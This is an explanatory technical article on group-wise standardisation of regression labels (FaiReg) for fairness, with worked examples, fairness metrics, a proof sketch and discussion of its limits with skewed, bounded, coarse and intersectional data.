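# Group-wise standardisation of labels for fair regression

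## What problem does adjusting the labels address?

Group-wise standardisation of labels is a method for training fairer regression models, which predict numbers. It changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. Before training, the analyst rescales the labels, which are the numbers the model will learn to predict, so that every group (men and women, say) has the same average and spread. The model can then no longer reduce its error by reproducing the original difference between the groups.

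Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns classification, where a model sorts cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". Analysts often turn numerical problems into classification problems. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, give the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Researchers have commonly reduced the scale to two categories, "low" (1 to 4) and everything above. But many organisations want the number itself, which leaves the decision to practitioners. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression* that practitioners tend to resist software that gives them a yes or a no, because it limits their discretion.

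Suppose a company wants to score video job interviews. Human annotators have rated each of its old recordings between 0 and 1 for how strongly the speaker deserves an invitation. This rating is the label, Y. Software turns each recording into measurements such as voice pitch and facial movement, which are the features, X. Training chooses a function f whose predictions f(X) are as close as possible to Y, usually by minimising the average squared difference. The protected attribute, S, is the group membership that predictions should not depend on, which here is gender. If the annotators gave women 0.55 on average and men 0.45, the label gap is the difference between these averages, 0.10. The prediction gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

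### Three sources of unfair predictions

Mohamed and Schuller (2022) introduced the method, under the name FaiReg, in *Normalise for Fairness*. There they distinguish three reasons why a model like this one may treat groups unfairly, which they call labelling bias, sampling bias and feature bias.

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded labels that differs between groups. If annotators rate a man 0.10 lower than they would rate a woman who gave the same interview, the model is trained to predict ratings that contain this error. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that there are unknown true labels, which a biased process has turned into the labels in the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records reflect companies' old preference for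 white men in board posts. Label bias can also arise without prejudice. In their second example, a hospital survey, one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region look more anxious than they are. Interview ratings are hard to check against the truth because a second panel of annotators may share the bias of the first. It is also impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a given label gap is bias at all.

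Sampling bias arises when one group is scarce. A model that minimises average error fits the majority first, because the majority's errors dominate the average. If men make up 5% of the recordings, an error of 0.2 on every man adds about as much to the average squared error as an error of 0.046 on every woman. Real datasets can be similarly imbalanced. Mohamed and Schuller trained their models on 8,000 recordings, of which only 283 show Asian speakers.

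Feature bias means that some features vary with group membership, as voice pitch does with gender. A proxy for the protected attribute is a feature, or a combination of features, from which one can partly infer it.

### Why two obvious remedies leave the gap in place

The simplest response is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs, but this fails when the remaining inputs include proxies for it. A model that minimises squared error predicts, for each combination of features, the average label of the people who share that combination. If pitch separated men from women perfectly and no other feature mattered, the model would predict 0.55 for every high voice and 0.45 for every low one, reproducing the whole label gap without using gender as an input. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) warn in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* that a predictor without access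 to the attribute can still be biased through correlated inputs.

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute by training decision trees on four datasets, with and without the attribute, and comparing how often each group received the favourable prediction.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (percentage points) | Gap without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |
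| Crime in US communities | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| Credit applicants in Germany | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
| Income in the US census | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |

Deleting the sensitive attribute roughly halved the gap in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the US census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Kamiran and Calders call this persistence of the gap the redlining effect. Their experiments used classifiers, and the size of the effect depends on the features, but the mechanism is the same for a regression model. Deleting the strongest proxies as well typically lowered the gap further in their experiments, but it also reduced accuracy.

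The other common remedy is to give scarce groups more weight in training. With n recordings in all, K groups and n_s recordings from group s, each recording from that group receives the weight n / (K × n_s). For 80 women and 20 men, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 50. This corrects sampling bias but not the label gap. All the men's ratings receive the same weight, so the weighted average for men is still 0.45. Mohamed and Schuller object to an earlier attempt to correct interview scores by balancing the groups, because giving men more weight does not change the fact that women received higher ratings.

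Weights can close a gap if they depend on the label as well as the group. Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted, a gap of 40 percentage points. Their "reweighing" gives accepted women a weight of 1.5, rejected women 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and rejected men 2, which makes the weighted acceptance rate 60% in both groups. However, the scheme relies on having only two possible labels. Interview ratings take hundreds of values, few of them shared by many people, so the analyst would first have to sort them into bins or estimate their density.

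### What counts as a fair prediction

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, state it equivalently as independence between prediction and group. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same share of each group then passes any cut-off applied to the scores. For example, if 30% of women score above 0.7, so do 30% of men.

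Mean parity is weaker, requiring only that each group have the same average prediction, for instance 0.5 for both women and men, however differently the scores spread around it. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, list it as "equal mean". They find criteria of this kind easier to interpret and more widely used than comparisons of whole distributions, though such criteria can miss disparities. Other criteria fall between mean parity and full demographic parity. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, consider full parity often too restrictive for regression and require the distributions to agree only at chosen quantiles, such as the median, or at chosen cut-offs. Wang and colleagues let the distributions differ up to a tolerance that the user sets.

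Correlation with group membership measures how far predictions rise or fall with a variable that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. For two groups it is the prediction gap in another unit. From the definition of the correlation coefficient one obtains

r = gap × √(q(1 − q)) / σ,

where q is one group's share of the data and σ the standard deviation of all predictions. A prediction gap of 0.05 with equal groups and σ = 0.1 gives r = 0.25. A correlation of zero therefore establishes mean parity and no more.

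Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it can detect a difference in spread that correlation misses. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, divide it by the entropy of the protected attribute to give a scale from 0 (the score contains no information about the group) to 1 (the score fully determines the group). In their simulations, a shift in one group's scores produced a value of 0.27, and a difference in spread produced 0.08. But analysts must estimate mutual information from a finite sample, and the choice of method can affect the result. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, studied a related family of measures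 and found that changing the estimator could change which of several algorithms looked fairer. Mohamed and Schuller use a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information and call it "statistical parity", which readers may confuse with the condition usually given that name.

Equal accuracy concerns a model's errors rather than its scores. A model that misses the label by an average of 0.08 for both women and men satisfies it, even if it scores one group far above the other. Mohamed and Schuller compare average absolute errors, while Chi and colleagues compare squared errors and use the term "accuracy parity".

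An invented example with four interviews shows how the measures can give different results. Annotators rated two women 0.5 and 0.7 and two men 0.3 and 0.5. Three models score the same people in the same order.

| Model | Women's scores | Men's scores | Prediction gap | Correlation | Mutual information (0 to 1) | Average error, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
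| B | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| C | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

Model A copies the ratings, so it is perfectly accurate for both groups, but its scores reproduce the whole gap between the groups' labels. Model B has mean parity, yet one man and no women pass a cut-off of 0.7, and each candidate's group can be identified from their score. Model C fully satisfies demographic parity but ranks the two men in the wrong order.

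Standardising the labels by group aims at mean parity and demographic parity. How close the predictions come to either depends on the distribution of the labels and on the proxies among the features. The method does not guarantee equal accuracy. Chi and colleagues proved that a constant predictor has the same squared error in two groups if their labels have the same mean and variance, as they do after standardisation. But a constant predictor gives every candidate the same score, and the guarantee does not extend to a model that uses the features. Error against the original ratings is also not an obvious measure of accuracy here, since anyone who suspects label bias has reason to distrust those ratings.

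### From changing class labels to rescaling ratings

Correcting labels before training is an older idea than FaiReg and comes from classification. Kamiran and Calders call their version "massaging". In the example of the ten applicants, a preliminary classifier first estimates each person's chance of acceptance. The procedure then relabels the rejected woman with the highest estimate (40%) as accepted and the accepted man with the lowest estimate (69%) as rejected. Choosing these borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy small. Three of five are now accepted in each group, and the total is still six. The number of swaps is the gap in acceptance rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the size of the dataset: 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. An ordinary classifier is then trained on the altered data and does not need an applicant's sex as an input when it makes predictions.

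Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, justify adjusting the labels by arguing that demanding demographic parity from a classifier, when its training labels lack it, in effect treats those labels as wrong. They add that a classifier trained on corrected labels doesn't need separately corrected features, because only the final prediction matters. They object to massaging because it requires an extra classifier to choose whom to relabel, and because it either flips a label entirely or leaves it unchanged.

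Neither objection applies to numerical labels, which can be changed by small amounts. Mohamed and Schuller adjust such labels by shifting and stretching all the ratings within each group onto a common scale. This requires no preliminary model to pick out individuals, and it preserves the annotators' ranking within each group because every rating in the group undergoes the same increasing transformation. The method shares an idea with Kamiran and Calders's work but apparently was not derived from it. Mohamed and Schuller do not cite them, and the one earlier treatment of label bias they report finding is a 2019 paper on classification by Blum and Stangl. Mohamed and Schuller's second variant, FaiRegH, combines the rescaled labels with the group-size weights n / (K × n_s), for data in which one group is both rated differently and underrepresented.

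## How are the labels standardised?

Group-wise standardisation measures how far each label lies from its own group's average, in units of that group's spread, and re-expresses this distance on a scale common to all groups. For a person in group s with label Y, Mohamed and Schuller compute the adjusted label

Y* = (Y − μ_s) / σ_s × σ + μ.

Here μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the labels in group s, while μ and σ are the mean and SD of all the labels. The fraction is a z-score, so a value of 1 means the label is one SD above the group's mean. Multiplying by σ and adding μ converts the z-scores back to the original units. The labels in every group then have mean μ and SD σ.

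Psychologists use similar arithmetic to construct test norms. *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for reporting such norms, describes estimating a separate mean and SD for each reference population when there are only a few, such as women and men. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotion understanding in videos, standardises by annotator instead. It converts each annotator's ratings to z-scores, averages them for each video and uses the overall mean and SD to map the averages back to the 1–9 scale. This removes differences between strict and lenient annotators, but not a bias that all the annotators share against one group of speakers, which is the kind FaiReg addresses.

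### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B are the same size. Group A's ratings have a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, and group B's have a mean of 50 and an SD of 8. The overall mean is 55. The overall variance is the average variance within the groups, (100 + 64) / 2 = 82, plus the variance between the group means, 5² = 25. The overall SD is therefore √107, or about 10.34, which is larger than either group's SD because it includes the difference between the group means.

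| Group | Label | z-score | Adjusted label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 0.8 | 63.3 | −4.7 |
| A | 60 | 0 | 55.0 | −5.0 |
| B | 58 | 1.0 | 65.3 | +7.3 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 55.0 | +5.0 |
| B | 30 | −2.5 | 29.1 | −0.9 |

Standardisation preserves the order within each group but can reverse it between groups. The person from group A with a 68 started ten points ahead of the person from group B with a 58 and ends two points behind. Anyone in group B with a label above 56.4 overtakes the person with the 68. Whether this corrects an error or introduces one depends on why the groups' labels differed.

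The method also stretches the labels, by 3% in group A and 29% in group B, so labels in group B below about 33 fall slightly even though the group's average rises by five points. Any other common SD would equalise the groups too. The average of the group SDs, here 9, would change the labels least. This matches the optimal shift-and-stretch maps that *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) derives for normal distributions.

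### From training data to predictions

In practice the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside the test data.
2. Compute the mean and SD of each group, and of everyone together, from the remaining training data.
3. Replace each training label Y with Y*.
4. Train a regression model to predict Y* from the features.
5. Score new people from their features alone.

The analyst removes the test data first to prevent data leakage, the use in training of information that would not be available at prediction time. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, leakage makes performance estimates too optimistic, so if the data are divided by an average, for example, that average should come from the training data only. An analyst who tunes a model by cross-validation, training repeatedly on part of the data and checking the result on the rest, likewise needs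 to compute new group statistics in each round. Mohamed and Schuller tuned their models this way, with the data in six parts, but do not report whether they recomputed the statistics each time. The estimates also need enough people in each group, because the SD of a group of one is zero and the formula fails.

Step 4 works with any regression algorithm because only the labels have changed. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) see this as a practical advantage of altering data in general, because people who receive the altered data can train fairer models without any further technique. However, they point out that several earlier methods give no guarantees when someone trains a different kind of model on the altered data.

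The analyst needs to know each person's group to adjust the training labels, but not to score new people. The analyst must not undo the adjustment after prediction, because that would bring back the gap between the groups and require knowing everyone's group. Software for transforming labels usually does undo the transformation. For instance, scikit-learn's *TransformedTargetRegressor* trains a model on transformed labels and then applies the inverse transformation to its predictions. That is sensible for a logarithm, but inverting this adjustment by group would turn a prediction of 65 into 69.7 for someone in group A and 57.7 for someone in group B.

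### The equivalence theorem

Mohamed and Schuller prove that training on adjusted labels with squared error is equivalent to minimising a different quantity on the original labels:

E[(Y − f)²] + 2 Cov(f, Y − Y*).

In this expression, f stands for the prediction f(X), and E is the average over the training data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. The proof rewrites the error on the adjusted labels in six steps.

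1. Add and subtract Y inside the square: E[(Y* − f)²] = E[((Y − f) + (Y* − Y))²].
2. Expand the square: E[(Y − f)²] + E[(Y* − Y)²] + 2E[(Y* − Y)(Y − f)].
3. Split the last product into a part with Y and a part with f: E[(Y − f)²] + E[(Y* − Y)²] + 2E[Y(Y* − Y)] + 2E[f(Y − Y*)].
4. Merge the two middle terms, which add up to the difference between the squared labels: E[(Y − f)²] + E[(Y*)²] − E[Y²] + 2E[f(Y − Y*)].
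5. Replace the average of the last product by a covariance plus a product of averages: E[(Y − f)²] + E[(Y*)²] − E[Y²] + 2 Cov(f, Y − Y*) + 2E[f] × E[Y − Y*].
6. Use the fact that Y and Y* have the same overall mean and variance. The equal means make E[Y − Y*] zero. Together with the equal variances, they also make E[(Y*)²] and E[Y²] cancel. Only the error on Y and the covariance term remain.

Mohamed and Schuller use both equal means and equal variances, but the theorem depends mainly on the equal means. Without them, the term 2E[f] × E[Y − Y*] would remain, and it changes with the model's predictions. If only the variances differed, the remaining term would be a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so the same model would still be the best. The equivalence therefore still holds with a different common SD, such as the 9 in the example. It does not carry over to other measures of error,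 such as the average absolute error, because the proof expands a square.

### Is the covariance term an unfairness penalty?

Mohamed and Schuller interpret Y − Y* as the unfairness in a person's label and the covariance term as the unfairness of the predictions. On this reading, training balances accuracy against a penalty for unfairness.

The covariance term can be interpreted as unfairness only if Y* is what the label should have been. The algebra alone does not justify that interpretation, because it holds for any replacement labels with the same mean. If an analyst shuffled the labels at random among everyone in the data, training on the shuffled labels would also be equivalent to minimising the original error plus a covariance term, but that term would not represent unfairness.

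Substituting the formula for Y* shows what the term contains. For a person with z-score z, the difference Y − Y* equals (μ_s − μ) + (σ_s − σ)z. With two groups, one of which makes up a share q of the data, a short calculation that is not in the paper then gives

2 Cov(f, Y − Y*) = 2q(1 − q) × label gap × prediction gap + 2E[f(σ_s − σ)z].

The term with the two gaps can partly be read as a penalty. In the example it equals five times the prediction gap, so it is 50 for a model that reproduces the whole ten-point gap. But a true penalty would be smallest when the gap is zero, whereas this term keeps falling as the gap reverses, reaching −50 for a model that puts group B ten points ahead.

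Only the error on the original labels prevents such a reversal. Suppose the features reveal only a person's group, so the model makes one prediction per group. The original labels pull the predictions for groups A and B towards 60 and 50, the covariance term lowers the first and raises the second, and the total is smallest when both are 55. If the covariance term counted double, the best predictions would be 50 for group A and 60 for group B, reversing the original gap.

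The other part of the expression concerns spread. In the example, it is negative for any model whose predictions rise with the labels within each group, because the overall SD exceeds both group SDs. Predictions equal to Y* have no gap between the groups, but their covariance term is still −27.8. The term is therefore better described as the correction that moves the model's target from Y to Y* than as a measure of unfairness.

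Unlike FaiReg, some methods use a penalty for unfairness. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) adds a measure of unfairness to the usual error, multiplied by a weight λ that the analyst chooses. It also treats the recorded label as a person's true merit and aims for similar predictions for people with similar labels, whereas FaiReg is designed for labels that may be wrong. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) penalises departures from mean parity.

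FaiReg has no such weight, but an adjustable version follows from the theorem. If the analyst trains on Y + t(Y* − Y), with t between 0 and 1, the covariance term is multiplied by t and the labels keep a fraction 1 − t of their original gap. In the example, t = 0.5 would leave a label gap of 5.

### Adding weights for group size

FaiRegH gives each person the group-balancing weight n / (K × n_s). The "balanced" option in scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight* uses the same formula, but counts the members of each class to be predicted instead of each protected group.

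The weights enter the calculation twice. First, they change the overall mean and SD used to adjust the labels. Suppose group A now has 80 members and group B has 20, with the same group means and SDs as before. The unweighted overall mean is 58, because group A has more members. The weighted mean is 55, halfway between the group means, and the weighted SD is again 10.34, compared with 10.43 unweighted. The weights do not change the group means and SDs, since all members of a group carry the same weight.

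The training error also uses the weights. It is the weighted average of (Y* − f)², so an error on someone in group B counts four times as much as an equal error on someone in group A. Weighting the error affects the model more than weighting the statistics, which only shifts and stretches the common scale for everyone.

If the analyst weights both, the theorem still holds, with weighted averages used throughout the proof. If the analyst weighted only the training error, the weighted mean would be 58 for the adjusted labels and 55 for the original labels, so step 6 would fail. This would matter little in practice, because a model with an adjustable constant would predict about three points higher for everyone.

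Weighted training limits the choice of algorithm. Sohn and colleagues note that some methods, such as nearest-neighbour regression, cannot use individual weights without substantial modification. FaiReg without weights does not have this restriction.

### Labels on a bounded scale

Many ratings have a minimum and a maximum, and adjusted labels can fall outside that range. If the ratings in the example run from 0 to 100, a 90 in group B becomes 106.7. Mohamed and Schuller's labels lie between 0 and 1, so their adjusted labels can also fall outside the range.

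For a model trained with squared error, this is mostly a problem of presentation. *Statistical approaches for service delivery differentials as assessed through a composite indicator*, a study of Ugandan local governments, points out that linear regression can produce values outside the scale even with unadjusted labels. The simplest remedy is to cut off the finished predictions at the limits, though this can reopen a small gap between groups if one reaches a limit more often. Cutting off the adjusted labels before training would make the group means unequal again.

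Some models only work with labels inside the scale. Beta regression, for example, requires values strictly between 0 and 1. *Thinking Inside the Bounds* describes a common workaround. The analyst rescales the data so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, then multiplies each value by N − 1, adds 0.5 and divides by N, the sample size. With 100 people, 0 becomes 0.005 and 1 becomes 0.995. If the analyst takes the limits from the adjusted labels and compresses everyone's labels in the same way, the groups keep equal means and SDs. However, how the analyst treats zeros can strongly influence the results, because the logarithm that beta regression uses changes very steeply near 0.

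Percentiles avoid the problem by keeping the results within the observed range. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) finds each value's percentile within its group and replaces the value with the one at the same percentile of the whole population. A person at the 90th percentile of group B would receive the value at the 90th percentile of everyone. The procedure was designed for the inputs to a decision rule, but the arithmetic works equally well for labels. Percentiles may also suit coarse ratings better. *ReasonEdit* (2026) describes z-scores as "not ideal" for ratings from 1 to 5, which take few values and do not follow a normal distribution, so it converts each annotator's ratings to percentiles.

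### Continuous attributes such as age

Mohamed and Schuller's formula assumes that the protected attribute has a limited number of categories. For two attributes, such as gender and race, they treat each combination as a group. Age has too many values for the formula, and the obvious solution is to divide people into age bands.

Age bands create artificial jumps at their boundaries. Suppose that average ratings fall by a third of a point per year of age, that the spread of ratings is the same at every age, and that people are evenly distributed across ages. The bands 25 to 44 and 45 to 64 then have means 6.7 points apart. A 44-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same rating would end up at least 6.7 points apart after the adjustment, although their age difference accounts for only a third of a point. In *Bayesian Gaussian distributional regression models for more efficient norm estimation*,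 Voncken, Kneib and colleagues (2020) describe the same flaw in the age norms of intelligence tests. Narrower bands reduce the jumps but leave fewer people for estimating each mean and SD.

Their alternative is to estimate both the mean and the SD as smooth functions of age, using everyone's data at once. Applied to labels, this gives

Y* = (Y − μ(a)) / σ(a) × σ + μ,

where μ(a) and σ(a) are the fitted mean and SD at age a. An ordinary regression on age would supply only the mean and assume the same spread at every age, which Voncken and colleagues consider often unrealistic for test scores. Their models use splines, flexible curves that bend locally to fit the data, together with a constraint that keeps the SD from becoming negative.

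With fitted curves, the z-scores may not average exactly zero, so the overall mean of Y* can differ slightly from that of Y. Adding a constant to every adjusted label makes the two means equal again, as the theorem requires.

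## When does a common mean and variance make the labels independent of the group?

Standardisation equalises the groups' means and variances, but independence requires the whole distribution of adjusted labels to be the same in every group. Whether standardisation achieves this depends on the shapes of the original distributions.

They do if the groups' labels belong to one location-scale family, which means that their distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch. All normal distributions form such a family, and so do all uniform ones. The common shape can also be lopsided, as long as every group shares it. In such a family, the label of a person in group s is

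Y = μ_s + σ_s Z,

where Z has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution in every group. Substituting this into the formula for the adjusted label gives

Y* = (μ_s + σ_s Z − μ_s) / σ_s × σ + μ = σZ + μ.

The group's own mean and SD cancel, so Y* is independent of S. The converse also holds. If Y* has the same distribution in every group, then undoing the adjustment shifts and stretches that one distribution, so the original labels must have formed a location-scale family. (Independent labels still don't guarantee independent predictions, because the features can carry information about the group.)

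Outside such a family, only the means and variances match. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* points out that no shift and stretch can turn one distribution into another from a different location-scale family. A small counterexample shows how much can remain:

| Label | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
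| Share of group B | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so standardisation leaves the labels unchanged. Yet each label occurs in only one group, so a person's label is enough to identify their group. A label of 2, for example, occurs only in group B. Label and group therefore have the maximum possible mutual information despite having zero correlation.

Mohamed and Schuller state the condition more loosely. They assume that all groups' labels follow the same family of distributions, with a different mean and SD for each group. This is not quite enough to make the standardised labels independent of the group. For example, pass/fail labels, coded 1 and 0, all follow Bernoulli distributions. If half of group A and a fifth of group B pass, the z-scores are 1 and −1 in group A, and 2 and −0.5 in group B. A fifth of group B then lies two SDs above the mean, and nobody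 in group A does. This is the largest difference possible at that cut-off. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution lies k or more SDs above its mean, which is a fifth when k = 2.

### Skewed labels

Mohamed and Schuller simulated a less extreme failure. They drew one group's labels from a normal distribution and the other's from a gamma distribution, which has a longer right tail. After standardising both groups, they estimated the mutual information between label and group at three values of skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetric distribution.

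| Skewness of the gamma distribution | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 2/√10, or about 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 |

For two groups of equal size, labels can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about the group, and even the most skewed labels carried only about a seventh of that.

A short calculation, not in the paper, helps interpret the smaller values. A density with slight skewness γ differs from the normal density by a factor of about 1 + γ(z³ − 3z)/6. The average square of the added term is γ²/6. For equal groups with nearly equal densities, the mutual information between label and group is about an eighth of that, or γ²/48. This gives 0.008 for the middle case, close to the reported 0.01, but only 0.0008 for the last, so most of the 0.006 reported there is probably error in the nearest-neighbour estimate. The formula also implies that halving a small skewness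 removes three quarters of the remaining information.

Mutual information is an average, however, so it can be small even when the tails differ greatly. A gamma distribution with skewness 2 has 5.0% of its values more than two SDs above the mean, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution. None of its values are more than one SD below the mean, compared with 16% for a normal distribution. An employer who invites only the top few candidates would notice the difference in the upper tail. Mohamed and Schuller judge from plots of their interview ratings that skewness is not a problem there.

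### Floors, ceilings and coarse scales

Scores on tests and rating scales often have differently shaped distributions in different groups. Lord (1954), in *A Survey of Actual Test-Score Distributions With Respect to Skewness and Kurtosis*, examined 48 aptitude and achievement tests. Score distributions tended to have a long left tail on the easier tests and a long right tail on the harder ones. Lord compared tests rather than groups, but the same test can be easy for one group and hard for another. The groups' labels would then tend to differ in skewness as well as in mean.

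A limit on the scale has the same effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* shows that a floor changes the mean, variance and skewness of scores together. Suppose an exam has a maximum score of 100. Without that limit, scores would be normally distributed with an SD of 20 in both groups, and the mean would be 100 in group A and 80 in group B. With the limit, half of group A and 16% of group B score exactly 100. After standardisation, that score is 0.68 SDs above the mean in group A and 1.25 in group B, so about 22% of group B and nobody in group A would clear a cut-off of one SD above the mean.

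Coarse scales break the condition, but the effect is smaller than it looks. On a scale from 1 to 5, suppose two groups have means of 3 and 2.5 and an SD of 1. The z-scores can be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in one group and −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. Every adjusted label reveals the group, so the mutual information between label and group is at its maximum. But a model trained with squared error predicts averages of many labels, so these half-point offsets mostly average out. For coarse labels, comparing the shares of each group above realistic cut-offs is a more useful check than mutual information.

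### Matching every percentile

In a hypothetical example from *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (Varley and Belle, 2019), salaries in group W are higher on average than in group V but less spread out, so V has more of the very highest earners. Subtracting each group's mean brings the two distributions closer in the middle but widens the difference at the top. Varley and Belle therefore match percentiles within groups instead.

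They apply this to a model's inputs. For labels, the formula is

Y* = Q(F_s(Y)),

where F_s(Y) is the share of group s with a label of Y or less, and Q gives the value at that percentile of a target distribution common to all groups. If there are no ties, people's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 within every group. Q turns this even spread into the same distribution each time, so Y* is independent of S whatever the original shapes.

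The target can be the distribution of everyone together. But averaging the groups' values at each percentile, weighted by group size, gives the target with the smallest mean squared change in the labels. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* gives the example of one group with values 1 and 4 and another with 2 and 3. Averaging the groups' lower values, and then their higher values, gives both groups the values 1.5 and 3.5.

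Sometimes a simpler transformation is enough. Varley and Belle's salaries follow log-normal distributions, so their logarithms are normal and form a location-scale family. Standardising the logarithms by group, then converting them back to salaries in the same way for every group, would make the salaries fully independent of the group.

Ties cause problems for percentile matching. Wang and colleagues, who match the percentiles of predictions, assume that no single value has a positive probability, which is false for ratings from 1 to 5. If 30% of a group received a 3, those people occupy a range of percentiles, say from the 40th to the 70th. Giving them all the same percentile leaves some difference between the groups. Drawing a random percentile from the range for each person removes the difference but gives different labels to people with identical ratings.

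Percentile matching also needs more data, because it estimates a whole curve for each group instead of two numbers. For normal labels and a group of n people, the standard error of the 95th percentile is about 2.1/√n SDs if the analyst reads it directly from the sample, and about 1.5/√n SDs if the analyst computes it from the mean and SD. Percentile matching therefore needs nearly twice as many people for the same precision at that percentile.

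Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, measured how limited data affects a related method that adjusts features. They designed the adjustment on 500 simulated points, with only about 25 in the smallest subgroup. A measure of the features' dependence on the group fell from about 7.4 to 0.09 on those points. On 5,000 new points it fell from about 6.3 to 0.4, which is over four times the dependence left in the original points. Adjusted training labels likewise match more closely across groups in the sample than in the population it came from.

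An analyst can also match more than the mean and variance without matching the full distribution. Charpentier and colleagues constrain predictions at a few chosen quantiles and describe such constraints as robust and simple to compute. A similar adjustment for labels could match the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and interpolate between them. Test developers face the same problem when they put two versions of an exam on a common scale, and they often smooth the score distributions first. Smoothing may not help enough when groups are very small.

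### Gender and race together

Even a perfect adjustment for gender and another for race can leave differences between their combinations. Suppose four groups of equal size have these average labels:

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| White | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Both races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is no gap by gender or by race, so standardising by either one, or by one after the other, does not close the two-point differences. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, yet accepts half of each gender and half of each race. They found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

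Treating each combination as its own group closes these gaps. It also closes the gaps between genders and between races, because the average for men is a weighted average of the averages for Black men and white men. Mohamed and Schuller tried all three options with two genders and three races. The table gives the correlations between group membership and the predicted interview score for new recordings.

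| Labels adjusted by | Female | Caucasian | African-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Gender | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Gender and race combined | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Adjusting for one attribute barely improved fairness for the other, while adjusting for both together worked about as well for each as adjusting for it alone. But Mohamed and Schuller report results only by gender and by race, so they could have missed a gap between, say, African-American women and everyone else.

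### Estimation error in small groups

Combining attributes produces small groups, whose means and SDs are hard to estimate. The standard error of a mean is the SD divided by √n. For Mohamed and Schuller's training data, this gives the following errors, in units of the group's SD. The last column assumes normal labels.

| Group | Recordings | Error of the mean | Error of the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
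| Caucasian women | 3,570 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Caucasian men | 3,300 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| African-American women | 579 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| African-American men | 268 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Asian women | 201 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Asian men | 82 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

An error of 0.11 SDs is large compared with the gaps the method is meant to remove. In the same data, the correlation of 0.07 between being female and the interview rating corresponds to a label gap of only about 0.14 SDs. If annotators treated Asian men no differently from anyone else, the adjustment would still typically shift their labels by about 0.11 SDs. The adjustment reduces the expected squared error of the group's average only if the true gap is larger than 0.11 SDs.

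The true error is probably higher still, because the recordings are 15-second clips cut from longer videos, and several clips can show the same person. If each speaker appeared in three clips whose ratings correlated at 0.5, the error for Asian men would be 0.16.

The problem grows quickly with the number of attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects simply turning every combination into a new group. Kearns and colleagues consider the statistical problem manageable, but their measure of unfairness gives less weight to smaller groups. Adjusting labels requires an accurate mean for each group, however small.

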